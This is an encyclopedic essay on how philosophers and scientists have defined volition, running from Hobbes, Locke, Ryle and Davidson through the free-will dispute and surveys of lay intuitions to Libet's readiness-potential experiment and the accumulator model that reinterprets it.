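# Defining volition in living and artificial systems, and how the free-will debate has got in the way

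## What volition means and how it differs from free will

Volition is the capacity to select and start one's own actions. Philosophers, neuroscientists, lawyers and AI researchers have each tried to define it because they sometimes have to distinguish what a creature or machine does from what merely happens in it.

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks whether or not the patient wants it to, and offering him money to keep still would make little difference. By contrast, a committee member who raises her arm to vote would have kept it down if she had disliked the proposal. A sneeze that a woman feels coming at a concert and holds back falls somewhere between these cases. She doesn't choose the urge, much as the patient doesn't choose the kick, but she does hold the sneeze back, so volition has to cover refraining as well as moving.

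The question about volition is what the vote has that the kick lacks. In the classic version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of someone's raising an arm once we subtract the arm's going up. Many early modern philosophers thought that a desire or an act of will remains, and that it caused the movement. Some recent philosophers reject the subtraction because they doubt that an action is a movement with something added. Whether the voter was free is a separate question. It concerns, for instance, whether she could have voted differently given her upbringing, the state of her brain and the laws of nature. Somebody who thinks that nobody is ever free still needs to tell the vote from the kick, for example when counting votes.

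### The neighbouring terms

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Someone who wants clean teeth and knows that dentists clean them still won't go to the dentist until they form an intention to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines agency as the exercise of the capacity to act. In the loosest sense, acid has agency when it eats into metal, but philosophers usually use the word only for the performance of intentional actions. Autonomy also requires that an agent govern itself by motives or policies it accepts as its own. Someone who acts on a craving they wish they did not have can therefore act with volition but without autonomy.

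Free will is volition plus whatever kind of freedom moral responsibility requires, and philosophers still dispute what kind that is. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. An incompatibilist may conclude that determinism is false or that nobody has free will.

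Agent causation is the view that the agent as a whole brings about an action, and that no account of events or states inside the agent can replace this. The idea often comes up in arguments about free will, but it is equally an answer to the question of what starts an action. A thing can start something and still have causes of its own. For example, a spark starts the combustion in an engine even though a battery and a timing circuit caused the spark. Defenders of agent causation think this sense of "start" is too weak for a person's actions.

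A functional definition defines a thing by what it does and how its parts contribute, whatever it is made of. A pump is anything that takes in fluid on one side and drives it out on the other, so both a heart and a machine in a waterworks are pumps. The standard philosophical theory of agency already has this form. On that theory, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way.

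The conditions in a physically grounded definition must also concern structure and behaviour that someone could check. It is hard to check that a knee-jerk kick has no mental cause, but much easier to find out whether the leg still kicks when the patient stands to gain by keeping it still, and whether the signal needs to pass through the brain (the spinal cord suffices). The definition can include words such as "desire" if it specifies which states of the system they refer to, or which tests would reveal them. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, is one much-debated way of supplying the tests.

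### Hobbes's last appetite

Thomas Hobbes made an early attempt at such a definition in chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he divided the motions found only in animals into two kinds. Vital motions, such as the pulse, breathing and digestion, continue throughout life and do not need imagination. Voluntary motions, such as walking and speaking, depend on a prior thought of where to go, which way, or what to say. Hobbes regarded that thought as itself a motion, left over in the body from earlier perception. He called the small internal motions that precede any visible one "endeavour", and distinguished appetite, which is endeavour towards a thing, from aversion, which is endeavour away from it.

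Deliberation is then a sequence of alternating appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same act, which ends when the creature does it or thinks it impossible. The will is the last appetite or aversion, immediately before the act or omission. The woman in the concert hall alternates between the urge to sneeze and the dread of disturbing everyone. The dread comes last, so she holds back voluntarily. The patient's kick is not voluntary because it involves no prior thought of where the leg should go.

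Hobbes accepted that, on his definition, animals have will, because they too waver between appetite and fear and so deliberate. He also held that someone who acts from fear of the consequences acts voluntarily. He rejected the schoolmen's definition of the will as "rational appetite" because it would make a voluntary act against reason impossible. He counted only the last inclination before an act, because if earlier appetites made the act voluntary, earlier aversions would make it involuntary, and the same act would be both.

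Hobbes's definition of will does not depend on whether determinism is true. In his account, appetites are motions in a body, with causes like any other motion, and a creature can have a will even though its appetites are caused. Snap actions are harder to fit to the definition. *Hobbes, Human Nature*, a set of teaching notes, treats an immediate, automatic act as willed because the first impulse is also the last. But Hobbes accepted "an appetite resulting from a precedent deliberation" as equivalent to his own definition, and by that wording a man who grabs a falling cup without deliberating has not willed the act.

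### Locke's power to prefer

John Locke started from a power rather than from an event, as Hobbes had. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he defined the will as the mind's power to prefer doing a thing to not doing it, and used "volition" for each exercise of that power. Volition as the capacity to select and start actions is thus closer to what he called the will. He saw that "prefer" was not quite the right word, since a man may prefer flying to walking and yet never will to fly. Willing, he added, is knowingly exerting a control that the mind takes itself to have. He did not keep to this very strictly, since he also said that a man who falls into the water when a bridge breaks under him has volition simply because he would rather not fall.

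Liberty, for Locke, is a different power from volition. It is the power to do a thing or not, according to which one prefers. In his example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. He stays voluntarily, though he is not at liberty to leave. The same is true of a paralysed man who prefers to sit still. The opposite of "voluntary" is therefore "involuntary", and an act can be both voluntary and necessary. Liberty does require volition, however, so a tennis ball has no liberty because it has no thought or preferences.

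This led Locke to his best-known conclusion on the subject, that asking whether the will is free makes no more sense than asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square. He argued in *Of Power*, the chapter of the *Essay* that contains this discussion, that the will and freedom are both powers and that powers belong to agents, so the proper question is whether the man is free. He objected that anyone who then asks whether a man is free to will whichever he pleases must suppose that one will determines another, and that a further will determines that one, without end.

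Locke's grammatical point is a good one, but it settles less than he hoped. An incompatibilist can drop the phrase "free will", talk only about the man, and still ask whether he could have preferred something else. Locke did, however, describe volition in a way that applies even to someone behind a locked door, so his description does not depend on the answer to that question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Freedom* records that Locke revised the chapter repeatedly and lengthened it considerably for the second edition of 1694. He had at first assumed that the greater good in view determines the will, but he came to think that only a present uneasiness does. His example is a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his estate, and resolves between bouts to stop. Then he misses his companions and his usual glass, and goes to the tavern. The drunkard selects and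 starts that walk himself, so he has volition, though not much autonomy.

### Ryle's regress

Locke had used an endless series of wills to argue against the idea of freedom to will. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) used a similar series to argue against acts of will themselves. He was attacking the theory that a movement is voluntary when a special inner act, a "volition", causes it. Suppose a volition makes my finger pull a trigger. If I cannot help willing to pull it, Ryle argued, it is absurd to call the pulling voluntary. If I will it voluntarily, then by the theory's own standard an earlier volition must have caused this one, and so on *ad infinitum*. A defender may answer that "voluntary" and "involuntary" do not apply to volitions. Ryle replied that "virtuous" and "wicked" would then seem not to apply either, which is awkward for moralists who base praise and blame on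 volitions.

Replacing the inner act with a choice runs into the same problem, because choosing is itself voluntary and would need a prior choice. Most voluntary actions also don't follow a period of indecision that a choice could resolve. Ryle saw further evidence against acts of will in the fact that nobody reports them outside philosophy, and that those who believe in them have trouble saying how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards.

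Ryle accepted the ordinary distinction between voluntary and involuntary. If a boy ties a granny-knot where he should have tied a reef-knot, we decide whether it was his fault by finding out whether he knew how to tie a reef-knot (had someone taught him, did he usually get it right, could he correct other people's?) and whether coercion, panic or numb fingers got in his way. We don't need to inspect his inner life. This is very nearly a functional definition, and every part of it can be checked. But it is narrow, because Ryle held that people ordinarily call an act voluntary only when it looks like a fault, and he traced part of the free-will problem to philosophers' wider use of the word. His usage leaves out acts such as voting, which is not a fault but still differs from an involuntary kick.

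The regress defeats any definition that treats willing as one more action, because willing would then need whatever makes other actions voluntary. Locke called volition an act of the mind, so his definition is vulnerable to it. Hobbes's is much less so, since he treated volition as an appetite, which is not something anyone performs. He would also have denied that it is absurd for a voluntary act to have an immediate cause the agent could not help. On that point, the dispute is between opposing convictions.

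### Davidson's climber

Donald Davidson's theory of action, the most influential modern one, explains actions by causes that are not themselves actions. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, lecture notes on the 1963 paper of that name, divides its core into two claims. First, an agent's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Second, the attitude and belief together cause the action. The case for including causes is easiest to see when someone has two reasons for doing the same thing. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get either at Gus the barber's. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go.

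In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson (1973) explained why this avoids a regress. Acquiring a desire is not an action, so it makes no sense to ask whether the agent can perform it. He also thought that, in most cases, it did not matter whether the agent could have had a different desire. For Davidson, people are free to do something, in a basic sense, if having the right attitudes is all it would take for them to do it. Roderick Chisholm, a leading defender of agent causation, disagreed. He held that an agent who could not have had the desire is not free to do what the desire would have led to.

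The same essay gives a counterexample to the theory as a definition. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. He did not choose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. Yet a desire and a belief that would have made letting go reasonable caused him to let go, which is all the theory required.

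Davidson compared the climber's case with an example of Daniel Bennett's, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The departure from the man's plan happens outside his body, and requiring that events follow the agent's plan may be enough to rule out such cases. In the climber's case, the problem arises between his wish and the movement of his hand. Adding a further wish, to loosen his hold, doesn't solve it, because that wish could also make him let go by unnerving him. Davidson held that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that meant.

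Hobbes's definition does no better here, since the wish to be rid of the weight may well be the climber's last appetite before his hands open. It also shares a weakness that Davidson noticed in Paul Churchland's proposed law of action. That law applies only if the agent has no "overriding" want, and it is unclear how anyone could tell that a want is overriding except by seeing it prevail. It is equally hard to tell which appetite is the last until the agent acts.

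Later causal theorists have tried to say what the right way is. Some require an intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to respond to feedback, which the climber's does not. His hands would not have opened differently if the rope had been stickier, or stayed shut if he had noticed a safety latch. Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during an action instead of what precedes it, and asked whether the agent's own mechanisms guide the movement.

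The feedback condition suits a physically grounded definition best, because we can test it by changing the rope and watching how the hands respond. On its own, though, it would also count some reflexes as volitional. The knee jerk belongs to a family of reflexes that adjust a muscle as the load on it changes, so responsiveness to conditions would not distinguish the kick from the vote. The definition must require the movement to respond to the agent's goal, and it must say in testable terms what it means for a system to have a goal.

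Davidson doubted that anyone could complete such a definition. A law of action stated in terms of beliefs and desires would still seem true by definition. A law stated in physical terms would be empirical, but he held that no strict laws connect the physical with the mental. He still maintained that freedom to act is a causal power of the agent. Someone who wants a usable definition can accept all this and use conditions that usually hold, as doctors do when they define a disease.

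Davidson's theory also limits who can have volition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that beliefs and desires of the relevant kind require language, so only humans have them. Other philosophers credit animals with such states when that best explains their behaviour, and some argue that there are simpler agents that represent nothing. If a cat stalking a bird selects and starts its own actions, then either the cat has beliefs or a definition of volition that requires beliefs is too narrow.

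## How the free-will dispute has made the word hard to use

A scientist who says that a cat selects and starts its own actions can easily sound as if she has taken a side on free will, even though the question seems to be one for people who study cats. Complaints about the vocabulary go back at least to 1862, when J. Lockhart Clarke, in *On the Nature of Volition, Psychologically and Physiologically Considered*, blamed part of the long controversy over the will on "ambiguity and misapplication of terms". He also blamed religious prejudice, and philosophers who assumed that everyone's inner experience was like their own.

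A more specific charge is that writers on free will have built five things into the idea of a will: exemption from causes, the ability to act differently in exactly the same state, the absence of degrees, moral responsibility, and conscious awareness of deciding. Each would make volition harder to define in physical terms or to test for. A writer can accept any one of them without the others, so the charge may be true of only some of the five.

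### Exemption from causes

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, imagined one man shooting another. Chisholm argued that if the gunman is responsible, he could have held his fire. If his beliefs and desires caused the shot, he could not have, any more than a weak dam can hold back a flood. He might be responsible for having those desires, but then the same question arises about them. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it. Chisholm therefore argued for agent causation, in which the man himself, rather than another event, causes at least one event in the act, presumably in the brain. The man need not know about this event. He makes it happen much as he makes the air move when he picks up a stick.

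On Chisholm's account, anyone who acts responsibly is "a prime mover unmoved". He accepted the consequence that, in a very strict sense, "there can be no science of man", because no law lets us deduce what someone will do from his desires, beliefs and surroundings.

If a physiologist traced the brain event to earlier events in the gunman's head, then by Chisholm's standard she would have shown that he was no more responsible than the dam, and that people were "mistakenly calling" the shot his act. She would not have explained how he chose to shoot. The same applies to Locke's drunkard if his craving was strong enough, even though he picks a tavern, finds the door and would turn back if it were shut. Chisholm thought that desires necessitate what people do "perhaps more often than not", so this would apply to much ordinary conduct.

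Roderick Chisholm expected critics to ask how an agent's causing a brain event differs from the event's just happening. He answered that in the first case the man caused it, and that nobody can say anything more informative about how one event causes another. But experimenters can often tell a cause from a coincidence by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect stops. They can't run this test on an agent, because they can't remove him and leave every event inside him unchanged.

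The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum defined free will more bluntly, as "the ability to violate physics", in a passage the philosopher Christian List (2025) quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?* Any mechanism that researchers find will count against free will in that sense. The charge is fair against definitions of this kind, and List rejects them for the same reason.

### The same state twice

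According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, incompatibilists typically hold that freedom requires the capacity to act otherwise "holding all the physical facts fixed". G. E. Moore and other philosophers proposed a weaker reading, in which "he could have done otherwise" means he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. We can test the weaker claim, at least roughly, by giving the committee member a proposal she dislikes and seeing whether her arm stays down.

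Chisholm rejected the weaker reading for much the same reason he disagreed with Davidson. A man terrified of dogs would stroke the dog if he chose to, but he may be unable to choose to. This is a good objection to Moore's translation, but it doesn't make the stronger reading any easier to use, because nobody can return a person to exactly the same total state and watch again.

The biologist Jerry Coyne, quoted in the Biola University Center for Christian Thought's *Agency and Neuroscience*, admitted that we "can't really rerun that tape" but still held that the laws of physics rule out such free will. These positions are consistent, because we can use a well-supported theory to draw conclusions about things nobody can observe directly. Observations can therefore still bear on the matter. In his doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) used the same general kind of evidence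 to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that the success of probabilistic models in science gives us reason to accept indeterminism.

Evidence about the laws of nature, however, applies to a reflex kick as much as to a vote. If determinism is true, neither could have gone differently in the same total state. If there is some real chance in how spinal neurons fire, perhaps the kick could have. The strong ability therefore doesn't distinguish the vote from the kick, which is a better reason to leave it out of a definition of volition than the difficulty of testing it.

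### Whether a will comes in degrees

In *A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will*, the neuroethicist Eric Racine (2017) argued that both those who defend free will and those who call it an illusion mostly treat it as a fixed property that an agent or a decision either has or lacks. He proposed an "instrumentalist" account, after the American pragmatist John Dewey, which judges a concept by how useful it is. On this account, free will and voluntary action, which he discusses together, lie on a continuum and change with a person's condition. Carrying out an intended action can strengthen them, and an addiction can weaken them. Racine therefore thought scientists should refine the concept instead of trying to settle whether free will exists.

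His evidence is weaker than his proposal. He relied partly on an experiment in which Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler found that people cheated more after reading a text that encouraged belief in determinism. The Open Science Collaboration, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the result in 2015. Even if the result had held up, it would mainly concern belief in free will. Someone who cheats after reading about determinism still selects and starts an action, as an honest participant does.

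The dispute does not force anyone to think of free will as all or nothing, either. Carstensen defends a graded account on which decisions can be partly random. He argues that agents who can decide to change their own motives have more control over that randomness, though some luck remains. In *What is Liberty?*, Córdoba, Dupré and colleagues hold that free will in the strict sense is impossible in a deterministic world, but they still distinguish several kinds of free action. A thirsty convict who drinks a glass of water acts freely in a general sense, which determinism allows. He acts freely in a stronger sense if he could have decided to go thirsty. The strongest kind of free action creates a new situation, and they think groups and even AI systems might be capable of it. Both works reject free will under determinism but accept degrees or kinds of it, so all-or-nothing thinking is a habit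 of some people in the dispute rather than a requirement of it.

### Responsibility and awareness

Chisholm's lecture starts by assuming that human beings are responsible agents and works back to what must be true of them. Defining the will this way excludes rats before anyone has studied them, because hardly anyone thinks a rat deserves blame. Yet we can infer very little about how a rat chooses between levers from its lack of moral understanding.

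List separates free will from moral responsibility. For him, free will has three descriptive conditions: acting on beliefs and desires, having alternative courses of action, and controlling which one happens. Moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, and he finds it plausible that great apes have free will without that capacity. His "free will" is thus close to what others call volition. Philosophers can reasonably define free will by responsibility, since responsibility is usually what they are arguing about, but it is a mistake to make responsibility a condition of volition too.

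Clarke clearly stated the demand for awareness when arguing against the psychologist Alexander Bain. Bain had proposed in 1859 that volition needs only spontaneous movement, which comes from stored nervous energy, and pain or pleasure, which selects among the movements. If a movement happens to relieve a pain, the creature keeps it up. After enough repetitions the pain brings on that movement directly, and Bain called this a full-formed volition.

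Clarke replied that pain also makes people wink and sneeze, which they do not do voluntarily. He thought a voluntary act requires a creature to compare alternatives and choose between them, which takes conscious intelligence. He therefore classed the actions of the lowest animals as "instinctive", neither voluntary nor involuntary.

The winking and sneezing are a problem for Bain. They support the demand for comparison, though, and Clarke assumed without argument that comparison must be conscious. That assumption predates the modern quarrel over determinism, since he could cite Aristotle and the Stoics for the view that willing requires reason. It still has consequences. When Benjamin Libet recorded brain activity that preceded people's reported decisions to move, some writers concluded that free will is an illusion. That conclusion follows only if a conscious decision has to come first.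 This part of the charge stands, although free-will theorists are not solely to blame.

### What philosophers and the public mean

Most philosophers apparently do not use "free will" in these demanding ways, which makes the charge less serious. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism (the view that people have a free will which determinism would rule out), and 11.2% towards the view that there is no free will. A compatibilist cannot consistently define free will as exemption from causes. The respondents chose to take part, however, and the survey covered only English-speaking countries and philosophers who publish in English.

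Carstensen found a different pattern among the public. He gave 158 people, none with a philosophy degree, short descriptions of imaginary universes and asked whether free will was possible in them. In the deterministic universe, Louis decides to have French fries for lunch, and would decide the same every time if someone turned time back to the moment before. In the probabilistic universe, Peter would sometimes choose salad instead. People tended to reject free will in the deterministic universe and accept it in the probabilistic one, though Carstensen had expected them to reject it in both. In 2025 he and three colleagues published a related result, summed up in the title *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*.

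Such results depend on whether people understand determinism. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias argued that many people wrongly take it to mean that a person's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what he does. Carstensen reports that in earlier studies this error correlated strongly with the answer that free will is impossible. He therefore stated explicitly in his own descriptions that beliefs and desires cause or influence decisions, and he tested whether participants had understood. Other participants make the opposite mistake. They assume that some things in the deterministic universe happen by chance, and then say that its inhabitants have free will.

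*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* goes further and casts doubt on whether surveys can reveal what people think about determinism until researchers control for such errors. In a comment on the blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, the philosopher Sam Murray reported that participants in his joint research tend to contradict themselves when asked about determinism. But bypassing may not be the whole explanation. In *Freedom From What?* (2022), one group's views about whether desires and decisions cause actions explained little of the link between determinism and their judgments of freedom or responsibility.

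People attribute free will more readily when a question doesn't mention determinism. In *What Does “Free Will” Mean?*, Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) described people whose behaviour had causes outside their control to 197 Americans. Most still judged that the person had free will when the cause was a preference, a genetic trait, brain function or advertising. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, a systematic review by Lam and Yeung, found that the ordinary idea centres on choosing without coercion according to one's own goals, while the evidence on determinism is inconclusive. *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will*, by Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz, found that people rated both arbitrary and deliberate decisions high on freedom and control, but that their ratings of the ability to decide otherwise did not always match.

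The public is more sceptical about machines. List cites a 2024 survey study by A. M. Astobiza and says that people's beliefs suggest a broadly negative answer to whether machines have free will. A "no" is hard to interpret because one person may mean that machines follow their programs, another that they cannot deserve blame, and a third that they feel nothing. Only the first answer comes close to addressing how a machine selects what it does, and it needs much more explanation.

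### Arguing without the word

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who ran the survey, proposed a test for such confusions in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was only about the word.

The online essay *Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will* describes choosing, without appeal to free will, as gathering information about which action is best and then performing it. By this definition, even a computer chooses which tasks to run on which processor. People differ from the computer, the essay says, because they revise how they choose when their way of choosing turns out badly. One commenter on the essay thinks people can stop using the phrase "free will" and never miss it. Another replies that avoiding the phrase is easier than avoiding the concept.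 He says that under determinism a person is like a train, which moves but cannot leave its tracks, unlike a car, which can be steered.

The second commenter is right that some disagreement remains. If we forbid "free" and "freedom" as well, Hobbes and Chisholm can still disagree about whether the gunman's whole state, with the laws of nature, fixed the shot, and about whether he deserves punishment if it did. The first question is factual and the second is moral, and a new definition answers neither. They can no longer argue over whether a shot that came from his own desires should be called "free".

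They also don't need to settle any of this before asking whether the gunman pulled the trigger himself or a second man forced his finger onto it. Chisholm thought the two cases were alike in responsibility if the gunman's desires made him shoot. But he could still describe them separately, and an investigator would look for different evidence in each. The word "volition" is useful for describing that difference.

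### The charge of evasion

Many philosophers regard this kind of tidying as a way of avoiding the problem. Campbell (1957), in *Has the Self "Free Will"?*, warned that it is easy to waste a great deal of labour on "a freedom which has almost nothing to do with" the one in the traditional problem. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), had called it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that an act is free because its causes lie inside the agent. He argued that those causes depend on earlier ones, which are no longer in the agent's power when he acts. Kant said this freedom is no better than that of a turnspit, a roasting spit that turns by itself once wound up.

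William James, in his lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), called compatibilism a "quagmire of evasion" that had hidden a real issue of fact. He asked his audience to imagine that he walked home along one street, was then returned to the door with the last ten minutes undone, and took a different street. A determinist must say that one of these walks was impossible, although both would look equally reasonable to an observer. James preferred the word "chance" because "freedom" had such flattering associations that both sides claimed it. By avoiding the disputed word, he in effect applied Chalmers's test more than a century before Chalmers proposed it, and the disagreement remained.

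Peter van Inwagen treated free will as a question of ability. His main argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either. He later objected to talk of "compatibilist free will", as if compatibilists and incompatibilists each had their own kind. He insisted that both sides use "free will" to mean being able to do something and also able not to do it, and that they disagree about whether anyone could have that ability under determinism.

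The American philosopher David Lewis replied that a person whose actions are determined may still be able to raise a hand that he keeps still. If he had raised it, the past or the laws would have been slightly different, but he would not have had to break a law. The argument continues, and defining volition won't end it.

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), Galen Strawson argued that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do, whether or not determinism is true. He reasoned that people do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts, they would have to be responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter. For that, they would have to have chosen their character using some principles of choice. But then they would have to be responsible for those principles too, and so on without end. Chance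 does not help, since nobody is responsible for a character they got by luck.

These philosophers are right about anyone who offers a functional definition as a solution to the traditional problem. List invites the complaint by keeping the name "free will", although he says he means it in a practically useful sense. Someone could accept van Inwagen's conclusion about what is up to us and Strawson's about what we deserve, and still count votes. Strawson assumes that people act and choose, and questions only whether they are ultimately responsible for what they do.

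### Options and ownership

Kant's turnspit is a harder case because it is also a counterexample to some definitions of volition. Once wound, it moves from a cause inside itself, so a definition that requires only an internal cause would count it as having volition. We need ideas from the free-will dispute to exclude it.

The idea of an option descends from "could have done otherwise". The turnspit has no other action it could take if the meat were burning. Functional definitions need options in some weaker sense than Chisholm's, and List finds them at the level of beliefs and choices rather than physics. Chisholm described an official who would never ask for a bribe, but who could not bring himself to stop someone from leaving $10,000 behind his garage. The official is able to refrain from seeking the money but unable to prevent its arrival. A definition therefore has to distinguish between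 particular options, including omissions, because a single verdict on whether he could have done otherwise would hide this difference.

The idea of ownership comes from the demand that an agent be the source of the act. Strawson's regress shows that ownership cannot require people to have made themselves from nothing. Even the self-revising chooser in the online essay made its first revision by a procedure it had not written. But Chisholm's example of a hypnotist who compels another man to shoot shows why we still need the idea. We can ask whether the shot would still have happened if the gunman had wanted something else, and then ask the same about the hypnotist.

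## What Libet's button-press experiment measured

Much of the argument about free will in neuroscience goes back to a small experiment in San Francisco. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to flex a hand whenever they felt like it and to report when they had first wanted to. Many later versions use a button press instead of a hand flex. Libet wanted to find out whether the wish to move came before or after the brain began to prepare the movement.

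### Hand, clock and scalp

Each student sat back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but each turn took only 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. Once the spot had completed a turn, the student could bend the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been at the first awareness of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and Libet measured all other times from that moment.

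Electrodes on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that can begin a second or more before a self-paced movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described it in 1965. In a single recording, the brain's other electrical activity swamps it, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the voltage leading up to it. Libet averaged 40 movements at a time, so he could not tell when the potential began before any single movement.

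Six students took part, but one had potentials so faint that much of her data was useless, so the results come from the other five. Over 37 series of 40 movements, the reported wish came on average 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In 20 series, the students said that every movement had been spontaneous, and the readiness potential began about 535 milliseconds before the movement, a third of a second before the wish. In 12 series, they remembered planning some of the movements, and the potential began more than a second before the movement. In the other five, which were also spontaneous, it began only 270 milliseconds before the movement and 87 milliseconds before the wish, though another way of measuring its start put the second figure above 300. The neuroscientists Chris Frith and Patrick Haggard give a single average of 635 milliseconds for the start of the potential (Frith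 and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*), which doesn't show how much it varied with planning.

Nobody can check from outside when a wish begins, so as a partial test Libet asked the students to time a faint pulse on the hand, given at random moments. They placed it 47 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting for this would put the wish at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. When they timed the movement, they placed it 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet suspected that they were sensing the command to move rather than the movement. Errors of this size make the figure of 204 milliseconds doubtful, but they are too small to account for the usual gap between the wish and the readiness potential.

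Libet concluded that the brain "decides" to start a spontaneous act, or at least to prepare one, before the person is aware of it, though he thought the results left room for conscious initiation of acts that follow conscious deliberation. Three of the five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them because no wish had come first. If a conscious wish must start every voluntary act, those movements were not voluntary, even though the students made them during the same task.

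### Removing every other cause

This task makes more sense as a test of one idea about free will than as a way to learn how people choose what to do. Libet (1999) later explained that the traditional view expects conscious will to appear before the readiness potential, or just as it starts, and command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet wrote that conscious free will would be tenable if the intention came first and "cannot exist" if it came second.

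The restrictions in the task suit that test. Libet gave no signal to move because a signal would have been a rival cause. He even told students who blinked to let the spot go round again before moving, in case the need to blink had prompted them. A purpose would also have been a rival cause, and bending a finger for no reason seemed to Libet and his colleagues to exclude "external psychological or other factors as controlling agents". Planning would have blurred the starting point, so they told the students to "let the urge to act appear on its own". The students had to time their own awareness because the experiment tested whether awareness came first.

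In the experiment, volition therefore meant an arbitrary urge that a person notices before acting on it. The committee member's vote fits almost no part of that description, because she raises her arm when the chair calls for a vote, does it for a reason, and may have made up her mind the week before. Libet's students had already agreed to make one kind of movement with one hand, so all they had left to choose was when to move. Frith and Haggard likewise object that the task leaves out choosing between alternatives, and that outside the laboratory people mostly act to achieve something.

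The students' urges also resemble the urge to sneeze at a concert. The students said the urges came "out of nowhere", and they sometimes let one pass and waited for the next. They did not select these urges, so the brain process that comes before one may not be a decision, just as the tickle before a sneeze is not.

### How noise can make a ramp

Libet may also have been wrong about what the readiness potential is. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, explained it with a "leaky stochastic accumulator". Psychologists often use accumulators to describe decisions about what someone sees. Evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. Libet's students had no evidence to add up, but in their model the general instruction to move at some point acts as a weak, constant push, and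 brain activity fluctuates at random. The push alone does not reach the threshold, so a student moves when the fluctuations carry the activity over it. "Leaky" means that the activity also keeps draining away, so old fluctuations soon stop having an effect.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a ramp. Suppose that at each step the activity loses half its value, gains 2 from the push, and then goes up or down by a random amount of at most 3. Without the random part it would settle at 4, where it loses 2 and gains 2 at each step. The hand moves when the activity reaches 8. In one trial, the last four random amounts are −2, +1, +2 and +3. Starting from 4, the activity falls to 2, then rises to 4, 6 and 8, and the hand moves. The table gives the last five readings from this trial and two others, lined up by the moment the hand moves.

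| | 4 steps before | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Trial 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Trial 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The average stays flat and then climbs to the threshold, although none of the three trials has that shape. The climb appears because we picked only the stretches that ended at 8. Nothing set it off two steps before the movement, since the push and the range of the random amounts were the same throughout. In the second trial, the activity had earlier risen to 6 and fallen back without any movement, but the average doesn't show this. With smaller steps and a slower leak, the climb becomes longer and smoother, like the one recorded at the scalp.

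On this account, the nearest thing to a decision to move is the crossing of the threshold, not the start of the readiness potential. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, Schurger and his colleagues put the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the wish to move. If this is right, the brain does not decide a third of a second before the person knows.

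Libet and his colleagues considered an objection of this kind in their 1983 paper. They replied that even if the activity were a random walk towards a threshold, something would have to start biasing the walk when the averaged potential begins, so the brain would still have started the act before the person was aware of it. Their conclusion does not follow, because in the example the push is present from the beginning of each trial, and no new bias starts when the average begins to climb.

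Schurger and colleagues also tested a prediction with a task in which, according to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, people pushed a button, sometimes when they liked and sometimes in response to a sound. If activity drifts at random, a person whose activity happens to be high when the sound comes is already near the threshold and should respond faster. A slow negative shift did precede the fast responses, and it began well before the sound, which people could not have predicted.

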